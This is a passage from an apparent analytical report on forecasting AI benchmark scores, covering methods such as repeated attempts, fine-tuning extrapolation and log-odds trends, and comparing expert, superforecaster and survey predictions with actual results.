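Contamination can usually be detected only after scores rise, when someone compares results on tasks the developer could see with results on tasks it couldn't. OpenAI has access to 28 of the 48 private problems in FrontierMath Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of those 28 and 50% of the 20 that Epoch AI held back, the opposite of what contamination would produce. A published shortcut can also raise scores without any leak. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro apparently solved one problem by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about.

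### Tasks that some system has already solved

Different systems often solve different tasks, so the share of tasks that at least one system has solved is usually higher than the frontier score. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that, on the benchmark's first three tiers, the best single run solved 29% of the problems, while 127 runs by various models together solved 57%.

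Two later records on Tier 4 show how well this sign works.

| Record run | Solved by some system before | Of these, solved again | Newly solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 13 of 48 | 11 | 4 | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18 of 48 | 17 | 1 | 38% |

Together, the two runs solved 90% of the problems that some system had solved before and about 8% of the rest. After GPT-5.4's tests, systems had solved 20 problems in total. Applying the same rates to the next record gives about 42%, and the actual score in May 2026 was 48%. The same method would then have predicted about 50% for the record after that, but GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September. Corrections to the problems explain some of that difference. The number of problems ever solved seems useful for predicting the next small gain, but it gave no warning of the jump to 97.6%.

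On LiveCodeBench Pro's hard set, the share of problems solved by at least one model correctly suggested a rise, though from very little data. According to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's article, the top four models had each solved one of the 15 problems. Together they had solved three, or 20%, while the best single score was 7%. GPT-5.2 then solved five, or 33%. The median expert's forecast for 2026 was 14%, below the combined 20% that existing models had already reached.

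Near the ceiling, the share of problems that at least one model has solved mostly shows how much room is left for models to become more reliable. On SWE-bench Verified, models had together solved 87% of the problems, and Epoch AI found it slightly puzzling that the best single score stopped at 80.9%. The top-scoring model may therefore keep failing a problem for a while after another model has solved it.

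Faulty tasks make the sign too pessimistic. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the models it had tested would solve less than 70% of FrontierMath's first three tiers even with unlimited reruns, and it allowed for errors in at most 10% of the problems. The later review corrected or removed about 43% of the problems in those tiers, which happens to be the share that no model had solved by October. The two groups won't match exactly, but many of the problems that looked out of reach probably had wrong answer keys.

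The share also grows with the number of runs, so it needs to be read alongside that number.

### Gains from repeated attempts

Running one model many times shows whether more tasks are about to come within reach. GPT-5 solved 29% of FrontierMath's first three tiers in one run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. Each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before:

| Runs | Solved at least once | Gain from the last doubling (points) |
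|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | – |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 |

Gains that shrink like this suggest that the model can solve only a limited set of problems. Epoch AI tested this by giving GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and GPT-5 solved none. But a problem that takes ten steps, each with a 50% chance of success, would need about 700 attempts for an even chance of being solved at least once. The test therefore can't distinguish problems the model can't solve from those it would solve only rarely.

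Repeated runs of a cheaper model may also predict how well a more expensive version does in one run. On Tier 4, the ordinary GPT-5.4 solved 38% of the problems at least once in ten runs, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% in a single run. This is only one match, but the comparison is easy to repeat on other tests.

### Purpose-built systems and sister tests

A high score by a system built for one test proves that the tasks are feasible, but it is a poor guide to when general models will catch up. On ARC-AGI-1, the 2020 contest winner was about four years ahead of language models. Specialized systems led by one year at the Mathematical Olympiad and had no lead on ARC-AGI-2.

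A rise on an easier test of the same kind (a sister test) has been a better guide to timing. ARC-AGI-2 reached 31% eleven months after o3-preview's result on ARC-AGI-1, and FrontierMath Tier 4 reached 31% thirteen months after o3's result on the main set. ARC-AGI-3 reached 30% only five months after ARC-AGI-2 reached 85%. These pairs include only tests that jumped, so they can't be used to estimate how often a jump follows a rise on a sister test.

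*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan et al., 2024) tested the idea more systematically. It reduced many benchmark scores to a few abilities, then applied those abilities to four supposedly emergent tasks, including two-digit multiplication and answering questions in Persian. The method could often predict where scores would take off, using only models that did slightly better than chance. The tasks had seemed to jump partly because earlier studies compared as few as five models of very different sizes, which can make a smooth but steep curve look sudden.

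Similarly, the first intercontinental missile cut the time to send a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace argues that an observer could have predicted this jump, because rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds and a ballistic missile has to be very fast to cross an ocean at all. The rise in rocket speeds was visible for years before it affected the record for delivery time.

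### Fine-tuning a smaller model

A model that fails at a task may still learn it from a modest number of examples. Training a finished model further on such examples is called fine-tuning. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) turned this into a forecasting method in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They found that fine-tuned models start to do better than chance at a lower level of general ability than models that see only a few examples in their prompt. More fine-tuning data lowers that level further.

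They measured general ability by the model's loss on its training text, which falls as the model improves, and described the score with a bent line:

score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

B is the score from guessing, A is how steeply the score rises, and E is the loss at which it starts to rise. They then modelled how E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E = k × (log D)^α + C

The constants k, α and C come from fitting the results of many fine-tuning runs. Setting D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the predicted take-off point for a model without fine-tuning.

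The researchers tested the method by fitting it to versions of a 3-billion-parameter model saved at different points in training, nearly all of which did no better than chance. They then compared its predictions with the results of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tests, the predicted take-off point was within 0.1 units of loss of the true one. An error of 0.1 could still mean a factor of two or three in model size, since by their own estimate for Meta's LLaMA 2 models, a gap of 0.15 units separates 70 billion parameters from 325 billion.

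They also measured how early the method can predict a jump by comparing the training compute of the strongest model used in a successful prediction with that of the first model to show the jump.

| Test | Lead in training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times |

If training compute grew fourfold a year, these leads would give about a year's warning on MMLU and GSM8K and about six or seven months on CommonsenseQA and CoLA. The GSM8K figure is based on the earliest successful prediction, although a later prediction made with more data failed.

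Snell and colleagues also tried the method on a harder case, APPS, a set of programming problems on which all three LLaMA 2 models scored below 0.2%. They predicted that scores would take off at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody has trained a larger model on the same data to check this.

All the models in each series shared the same basic design and training method, so the predictions assume that only size and the amount of training change. Someone using the method could have predicted that a bigger version of an existing model was close to being able to do a task, but probably not that reasoning models were coming. The method also requires open models and training examples for the task, and many of the hardest tests have no such examples.

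### Predicting a score from a description

If no model has taken a test, a description of the test may be the only evidence available. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) collected 2,290 results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and descriptions of the tasks and conditions. They removed the tests' names and scores and asked other language models to predict the results.

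GPT-5 did best, with an average error of 14.8 points on results published in 2025. Always guessing the average score would have given an average error of 23.0 points. In a small comparison, seven doctoral students made 140 predictions with an average error of 19.6 points. GPT-5 with web search had an average error of 14.1 points on 79 newly published results, so memory of published scores probably doesn't explain its success.

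An error of 15 points is too large for a test with scores near zero, because a forecaster couldn't distinguish a score of 1% from one of 15%. GPT-5 was better at predicting which of two subsets of the same test would be harder, especially when the true scores were far apart. Such comparisons could help a forecaster judge whether a new test is harder than a related test with known scores.

The method is also limited for predicting jumps because it estimates how existing models will do today, not how future models will do. Another limit is that Park and colleagues rebuilt their descriptions from finished papers, which usually contain more detail than an early plan for a test. Among the 100 largest errors they examined, 32% came from underestimating how mistakes add up over several steps, the same effect that keeps scores on long tasks near zero.

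### Turning causes and signs into a number

A forecaster can combine the plain extrapolation with the possibility of a break by weighting the two:

chance of reaching the target = (1 − q) × chance without a break + q × chance with a break

Here q is the chance that a real break happens early enough to affect the result. The earlier estimate of a one-in-three chance of a jump each year is too high for q because it includes apparent jumps that a log-odds extrapolation already predicts. Of the six recent rises behind that estimate, about half involved a clear change of pace or a sudden step in log-odds. Halving the estimate gives about one in six, which the example below rounds up to 20%.

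The size of a break is the actual gain minus the gain the earlier trend predicted for the same period. AI Impacts measures jumps in technology the same way. In log-odds, the break was about 2.3 units on MATH in 2022 and about 3.6 on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024. Those are famous cases, so a typical break is probably smaller. The general pace doubled in 2024, but this added only about one unit a year on a test with a slope of 3.

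Suppose the best score on a test rose from 1.1% to 3% in the past year, or one unit in log-odds, and we want to estimate the chance that it will reach 25% within the next year. Another year at the same pace would bring it to 7.8%. The calculation below assumes that the error around each central forecast follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.7 units, to allow for luck and small changes of pace. It also assumes that a break, if one comes, adds one unit with a probability of 50%, two units with 30% and 3.5 units with 20%.

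| Case | Probability | Central forecast | Chance of at least 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 80% | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| Break of 1 unit | 10% | 19% | 29% |
| Break of 2 units | 6% | 38% | 81% |
| Break of 3.5 units | 4% | 74% | Over 99% |
| All cases together | 100% | 9.3% | 14% |

Allowing for a break raises the central forecast only from 7.8% to 9.3%, but it makes a score of 25% more than five times as likely. The score with a one-in-ten chance of being exceeded rises from 17% to 32%. A forecaster who gives only the most likely score would leave out most of this difference.

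A forecaster can then use early signs to adjust q. A chance of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. If a sign is twice as common before breaks as at other times, seeing it changes the odds to 2 to 4, a chance of 33%, and the chance of reaching 25% rises from 14% to 21%. The factor of two is a guess, because nobody has measured how much more common any of these signs is before a break. Several signs may also have the same cause, such as a new model that raises the score on a sister test and solves a few new tasks on this one, so multiplying by a factor for each sign would exaggerate the evidence. The share of tasks ever solved is more useful for adjusting the forecast that assumes no break, since on Tier 4 it predicted small steps but missed the large one.

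### How weak the evidence for the rate is

Other ways of choosing q give very different values. In Grace's data, 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps. For a benchmark with five new records a year, that would mean about a 7% chance of a jump each year. However, her threshold was much higher, and she had looked for trends likely to contain jumps. General AI ability has had one well-supported break and one possible break since early 2023, which suggests 25% to 50% a year.

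| Basis for q | q | Chance of at least 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Large jumps in other technologies | 7% | 6% |
| Recent jumps on AI benchmarks | 20% | 14% |
| Breaks in general AI ability, upper estimate | 50% | 31% |

Even for older technologies, the rate of jumps depends on what counts as one case. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *a prior for technological discontinuities*, AI Impacts had investigated some of the post's most promising categories and found jumps in about 42% of those it investigated. But a category such as robotics contains many technologies, most of which may never have jumped, so the rate for a single technology could be far lower.

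The assumed break sizes matter about as much as the rate. With q at 20%, the chance of reaching 25% would be 8% if every break were one unit and 22% if every break were 3.5 units.

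## What experts and forecasters expected, and what happened

Since 2016, several groups have asked AI researchers and practised forecasters to predict benchmark scores or the dates of AI milestones. Enough time has passed to check many of their predictions. Most forecasts of benchmark scores were too low, though a few were too high. It is harder to say who forecast best, because each exercise recruited its participants differently.

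| Exercise | When people answered | Participants | How the organisers found them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts surveys | 2016, 2022 and December 2024 | 352, about 740 and over 1,000 AI researchers | Contacted authors of papers at leading conferences |
| Contest on Hypermind, a forecasting platform | 2021 | 60 to 70 forecasters | Open to the platform's users, with small cash prizes |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | June to October 2022 | 169 experts and superforecasters | Recruited for expertise or past accuracy |
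| AI Digest survey | Around the start of 2025 | 421 people | Posts on X and a newsletter |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) | Monthly since mid-2025 | 339 experts, plus superforecasters and members of the public | Selected the experts individually |

### Four benchmarks in the 2021 contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned the Hypermind contest. Participants forecast the best score on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. The table compares their central forecasts for June 2022 with the results.

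| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 1.9 too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 0.4 too low |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% | 0.1 too low |
| CIFAR-10 (images altered by an attacker) | 70.4% | 66.6% | 0.2 too high |

On MATH and MMLU, the results fell outside the range that forecasters had given a 90% chance. They had not expected MATH scores to pass 50% until 2025. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about the future of AI, reports that they thought a score above 20% in 2022 was extremely unlikely.

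The forecasts for MATH were wrong partly because of bad luck. Google published Minerva's score of 50.3% on the day the forecasts came due. If Google had published it a day later, the best score on the due date would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecasters' mistake was giving a range so narrow that it left almost no chance of a jump.

The contest's design may have contributed. Prizes averaged only about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a team with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores for 2026 with no such limit. The team gave only about a one-in-four chance that the 2026 score would exceed Minerva's 2022 score.

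Steinhardt had expected even slower progress than the contest's forecasters. His next forecasts, published in July 2022, just after Minerva, were much more accurate. According to his *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), the MATH result for June 2023, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result, 86.4%, was at the 66th. Hypermind's forecasters also did well on MATH that year, but their median for MMLU was only 72.5%. Steinhardt estimated that combining the methods of two existing models would already have given 74.2%.

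He had listed the ways MATH scores might rise and estimated how many points each would add. He expected only some of these to happen, but most did, and he forgot that future models would also train on more data. Two good forecasts are little evidence of skill, though, and these were easier than the 2022 forecast for MATH because the jump had already happened.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament in which superforecasters and experts on various threats to humanity made forecasts and then tried to persuade one another. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the superforecasters and the AI experts had assigned to four results.

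| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four questions, but some of their advantage probably came from following the news. In the tournament's first round, the superforecasters were 95% sure that the best MATH score in 2024 would be below 55%. They had missed Minerva's result, which came out around then, and Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have done better simply because they knew about it. The tournament also had few AI experts, as *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* notes, so the comparison depends on a small group and four questions.

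The superforecasters and the experts both expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did and carbon capture to grow much faster than it did, so their low AI forecasts did not come from general caution about technology. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts in each field.

Discussion between the groups didn't always help. The groups ended up predicting that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost between $100 million and $180 million, while Planned Obsolescence forecast that the largest run would cost over $1 billion by 2025. According to a reader's comment on that article, the experts started with much higher figures and lowered them after the discussion.

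### A bet on Olympiad gold

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two well-known writers on AI risk, made a bet on the Olympiad in early 2022. Christiano's final estimates, quoted on the prediction market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* on Manifold, were an 8% chance that an AI system would win gold by 2025 and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold-level ability at more than 16%.

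Yudkowsky and Christiano bet credit for good judgment instead of money. If a system won gold, Yudkowsky would earn one bit of credit, because he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had. If none did, Christiano would earn only about 0.13 bits, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. Yudkowsky therefore had much more to gain, but was less likely to win.

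Yudkowsky won the bet when Google and OpenAI achieved gold-level scores in July 2025. Manifold records some confusion over whether the deadline was the 2025 Olympiad or the end of that year, but the results met both. The outcome is stronger evidence against very low estimates, such as the superforecasters' 2.3%, than for Yudkowsky's view of AI progress. He had committed only to a probability above 16%, so he may not have expected gold either.

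The 2025 problems also made gold easier to reach for a system that could solve everything except hard problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains that an Olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but the 2025 Olympiad had only one hard problem. With the usual mix, such a system would solve four problems, which earned only silver in 2024. In 2025 it could solve five, just enough for gold.

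No system solved the hardest problem in 2025. A year later, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), several systems earned a perfect score of 42. Different problems in 2025 might therefore have delayed gold, but probably not by more than a year.

### Five benchmarks in 2025

Respondents to the AI Digest survey predicted the best scores at the end of 2025 on five benchmarks related to AI research. Epoch AI reports the starting scores and the results. AI Digest raised some of the starting scores after OpenAI announced o3.

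| Benchmark | Starting score | Starting score with o3 | Median forecast | Result | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | Under 0.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.5 too high |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% | 0.6 too low |
| Cybench | 35% | – | 62% | 82% | 1.0 too low |
| RE-Bench (1 = human experts' baseline) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | – |

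The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, but it is weak evidence that people can foresee a jump from near zero. Participants who saw o3's score already knew that the jump had happened. They only had to predict a rise from 24% to 40%, which is about 0.7 in log-odds, whereas a rise from 2% to 40% is 3.5.

The few dozen explanations that participants gave help account for the other errors. Some who forecast low scores on Cybench argued that the test was hard, but did not extend the past trend. Some expected a fast rise on SWE-bench Verified because they thought scores had reached the steep part of the S-curve. But a score of 72% is past the steepest point, so the same pace of progress adds fewer points each year.

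The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, made a larger error on the same benchmark. Its scenario *AI 2027*, which describes very fast AI progress, predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that the best score was 74.5%. That was a rise of 2.5 points from 72%, about a fifth of the predicted rise.

That benchmark was not typical of the scenario as a whole. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which makes the scenario one of the more accurate forecasts in his October 2026 review.

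### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, now runs LEAP, a panel of experts from industry, universities and policy organisations who answer new questions every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In November and December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, the competitive programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030.

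GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the experts expected. That score comes from only 15 problems, so luck may explain part of the forecasting error. Individual forecasts varied widely, with a quarter of the superforecasters expecting at least 60% by 2030.

The best score on FrontierMath passed most of the LEAP panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 within months. Todd joined the panel in August 2025, when the best score was about 25%, and predicted 32% for the end of 2026. He reports that most of the panel predicted less, but the best score was already about 40% by the end of 2025. He gives a best score of 94% for September 2026. That figure is partly due to Epoch AI's correction of faulty problems, but scores on the uncorrected test had already passed his forecast.

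The AI Digest participants had given a median forecast of 40% for the end of 2025, which was higher than Todd's forecast for a year later. They answered months before Todd, but those who had seen o3's result knew of nearly the same starting score, so the two groups disagreed much more about the pace of progress than about the facts.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked about METR's 80% time horizon. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives each group's median forecasts.

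| Group | Longest horizon by the end of 2026 | Year of the first 8-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That exceeded the public's forecast for the end of the year and nearly reached the other two forecasts.

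The median expert forecast a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months. That means doubling about every seven months, in effect a return to the slower pace before 2024. Todd's forecast of 6 hours implies doubling about every four months from the same starting point, and in October he considered it on track.

Todd traces his earlier errors to two causes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. He scored five LEAP forecasts. Three results fell within his stated range, and two were well above it.

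### Milestones in the AI Impacts surveys

In 2016, AI Impacts contacted researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading AI conferences, and 21% replied to its survey. They estimated when AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a high-school history essay.

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, judged that 10 of the milestones had happened by early 2023, while the researchers' forecasts implied about nine. He calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The researchers scored 0.19, while answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. If all their dates had been closer or further away by a factor of 1.5, the score would have been worse, at about 0.26 or 0.27.

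The researchers were better at predicting how many milestones would happen than which ones. Someone who knew only that 10 of the 32 milestones would happen, and gave each the same 31% chance, would have scored 0.21, nearly as good as the researchers' 0.19. Levermore found that AI had advanced faster than the researchers expected in writing and programming, and more slowly in games and robotics.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in summer 2022, mostly with new participants, and the forecasts were much worse. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares both sets of forecasts with what had happened by early 2023.

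| Milestone | Median in 2016 | Median in 2022 | Happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best players at the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by early 2023 |
| Match the top competitors in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | Not by early 2023 |
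| Prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | Not by early 2023 |

Nine milestones happened earlier than the 2022 median forecast, and none happened later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. They also gave future dates for poker and Python programming, which AI systems had already mastered, so even researchers who had published at AI conferences evidently hadn't kept up with the whole field.

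Alexander suggests that people choose a number of years to express how hard a task sounds. Tasks of medium difficulty got about five to ten years in both surveys. That was roughly right in 2016, but by 2022 many of those tasks were months away. The evidence only partly fits this explanation. If people had given the same number of years in both surveys, the median date would have moved six years later, but it moved three.

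The wording of a question also changed the answers. In 2016, researchers' median estimate was that AI would have a 50% chance of being able to write a top-40 song within ten years. When AI Impacts asked for the probability that AI could do this within ten years, the median answer was 27.5%. Asking for both a date and a probability can show whether someone has a settled view.

### Dates for a major unsolved problem

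In December 2024, AI Impacts asked over 1,000 researchers when AI would solve a major unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. It published the results in September 2026. According to Todd, their median answer was about 2054.

Other forecasters expected it sooner. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) has a median of December 2035 from 17 forecasters, even though it requires the AI system to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked a weaker question, which also counted substantial help from AI. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040, Murphy and colleagues report. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

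The Navier–Stokes and Riemann hypothesis proofs both came in autumn 2026. Claude's help with the Riemann proof appears to satisfy LEAP's question, but neither proof has yet met Metaculus's stricter conditions, which include journal review. Even if mathematicians take several years to accept the results, the researchers' median forecast will have been more than two decades too late.

Forecasters who gave a date 30 years away may have meant little more than "very hard". Alexander describes Platt's law, an old observation that forecasts of transformative AI are always about 30 years from the day someone makes them. Todd explains that his own estimate was low because he expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea.

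### Forecasts that were too high

Forecasters in a Metaculus tournament underestimated AI benchmark scores but overestimated computing hardware and the number of research papers. Taken together, their forecasts were neither too high nor too low. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned the tournament's 111 questions about AI progress, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023.

The largest errors on hardware came from a rise in the price of graphics chips, probably caused by pandemic shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Some of the questions, such as those about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, had little to do with AI. When forecasts were too high, the result was usually below the level that forecasters had given a 90% chance of exceeding.

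Benchmark forecasts on Metaculus could also be too high. *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* (elifland, 2022) asked about the hardest QuALITY questions at the start of 2025. The 36 forecasters expected 80.6, but the result was 69.7. In the 2022 tournament, both groups' forecasts for QuALITY had been too low. The questions used different parts of the test and different scoring, so forecasters who are right about the general pace of progress may still be wrong about the score on a particular version of a benchmark.

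### How the groups compare

In Todd's review, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. This matches the 2022 tournament, but the group labels cover very different people.

LEAP (2025) lists 277 experts in its August and September survey, of whom 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, and 157 were economists or research staff at policy organisations. AI Impacts surveyed only AI researchers, but any published author at the conferences qualified, whatever their specialty. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first AI Impacts survey, found large differences between the forecasts of researchers from Asia and North America.

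The AI Digest participants came closest on benchmark scores. According to Epoch AI, 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. However, they had chosen to take part, and many already expected fast progress, which is what happened that year. In a slow year, the same group might have done worst. Within the group, those who expected such machines by 2030 gave higher forecasts but were no more accurate than the rest.

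People close to AI development may also know results before the public does. One participant in both the Hypermind contest and the 2022 tournament wrote in a comment on Steinhardt's article that he skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for months. Others may have used such knowledge, which would make their forecasts more accurate but would not show that the results could have been predicted from public evidence.

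Company leaders are the hardest group to judge. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months. But they chose when to make public statements, usually gave no probabilities, and did not answer the same questions as the other groups. They also know their companies' plans and have reasons to sound confident. Todd says Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the recent progress in mathematics. One correct prediction picked out afterwards is weak evidence of how often Schmidt or other executives are right.

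Superforecasters may no longer be the most cautious group. In LEAP's 2026 survey, they expected the first 8-hour horizon two years earlier than the experts did. On a ten-point scale of how much AI will affect society by 2040, superforecasters who answered both times had raised their average by 0.39 points over the previous nine months, compared with 0.20 for experts. A correction based only on their errors in 2022 could now make their forecasts too high.

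## Trend extrapolation and expert expectation on the same questions

The most direct comparison of the two methods comes from the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. On the 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025, individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change from the current value and one that extended the current trend. The participants' median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. The Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that this median beat the no-change algorithm, and no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

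The questions suited the algorithms because many asked about unlikely events that did not happen or about quantities that change slowly. Most had nothing to do with AI, and the institute's summary gives no separate result for the algorithms on AI questions. A no-change rule would clearly have failed on the three language benchmarks and the Olympiad gold medal, since AI systems improved greatly on all of them. People also did badly on these questions, with superforecasters giving the actual results an average probability of 9.7% and the experts giving them 24.6%.

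The Metaculus tournament on AI progress compared the crowd's forecasts with a much easier baseline, which spreads probability evenly over all possible answers, as someone with no information would. Open Philanthropy's analysis found that about 70% of the crowd's final predictions beat this baseline. Accuracy did not fall on longer-range questions or improve with more forecasters, though every question had at least 25.

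*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends regular tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate track records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. Scoring a simple trend extrapolation on the same questions would take little extra work, and would show how it compares with expert forecasts much better than the 2022 results can.

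### Lines through the early scores

For individual benchmarks, we can rebuild the comparison by extending the scores that forecasters could have seen. We calculated the two extrapolation columns below in hindsight, and nobody published them as forecasts at the time.

| Benchmark and target date | Scores then known | Straight line | Line in log-odds | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
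| MATH, June 2022 | 5.4% and 6.9% (two sizes of GPT-2) | 10% | 12% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MATH, June 2023 | 6.9% (March 2021), 50.3% (June 2022) | 85% | 89% | – | 69.6% |
| ARC-AGI-1, December 2024 | 0% (2020), 5% (May 2024) | 6% | 7% | – | 75.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 2% (November 2024), 24% (December 2024) | 100% | Over 99% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 1.96% (2023), 71.7% (December 2024) | 100% | Over 99% | 88% | 80.9% |
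| Cybench, end of 2025 | 35% | – | – | 62% | 82% |

Some rows have caveats. The first row extrapolates scores by model size and assumes the forecaster knew that Google's next large model would have 540 billion parameters. The ARC-AGI-1 row covers only language models and counts GPT-3's zero as 0.5%. The SWE-bench row starts with a score on the full benchmark and ends with one on its checked subset, which probably exaggerates the rise. Cybench had only one score, which is too few to extrapolate a trend.

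Both kinds of line fall far short of the results when drawn before a jump, and the choice of scale hardly matters over less than a year. Lines drawn just after a jump go far too high because they extend the pace of the jump. The median forecasts are closer to the results than either line in every row that has both forecasts and lines, but the lines for FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified are easy to beat, since few people would seriously expect the pace of o3's arrival to continue for a year.

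Forecasters in the 2021 contest were also doing something close to extrapolation. *AI forecasting one year in*, a review of the contest, lists trend extrapolation among the techniques that Hypermind's forecasters use, along with base rates and comparing expert views. Their central forecasts for MATH were 12.7%, 21%, 31% and 52% for 2022 to 2025. In log-odds, these rise by 0.5 to 0.9 a year, which is fairly close to a straight line. So the forecasters expected steady progress and had not misread the percentage scale, but Minerva's result was a break from that steady progress.

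A year later, expert judgment was clearly more accurate than trend extrapolation. Steinhardt's forecast for June 2023 was close to the actual score, while extending the rise in scores up to Minerva gives 85% to 89%.

### ARC-AGI-1 worked in full

ARC-AGI-1 scores best show how much of a surprise comes from the scale. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in May 2024. A straight line through those scores rises by 1.25 points a year. At that rate, going from 5% to o3-preview's 75.7% would take about 57 years.

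In log-odds, 5% is −2.94 and 75.7% is 1.14, a difference of 4.08. The pace depends on the value we substitute for GPT-3's score of 0%.

| Assumed true rate in 2020 | Gain per year in log-odds | Years from 5% to 75.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.13 | 31 |
| 0.5% | 0.59 | 7.0 |
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 4.1 |
| 0.01% | 1.57 | 2.6 |

A model with any of the four true rates could score zero on 100 tasks, though at a rate of 3% this would happen only about 5% of the time. The forecast therefore ranges from under three years to about 31, and the scores alone can't narrow that range. The more natural choices give a wait of seven years for a rate of 0.5% and four years for 0.1%.

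It took seven months. Switching to log-odds cut the error from more than half a century to between three and seven years, but a forecaster would still have been badly surprised. No reasonable choice for the first score fixes this, because GPT-3 would have needed a true success rate of about one in ten trillion for o3-preview's result to fall on the trend.

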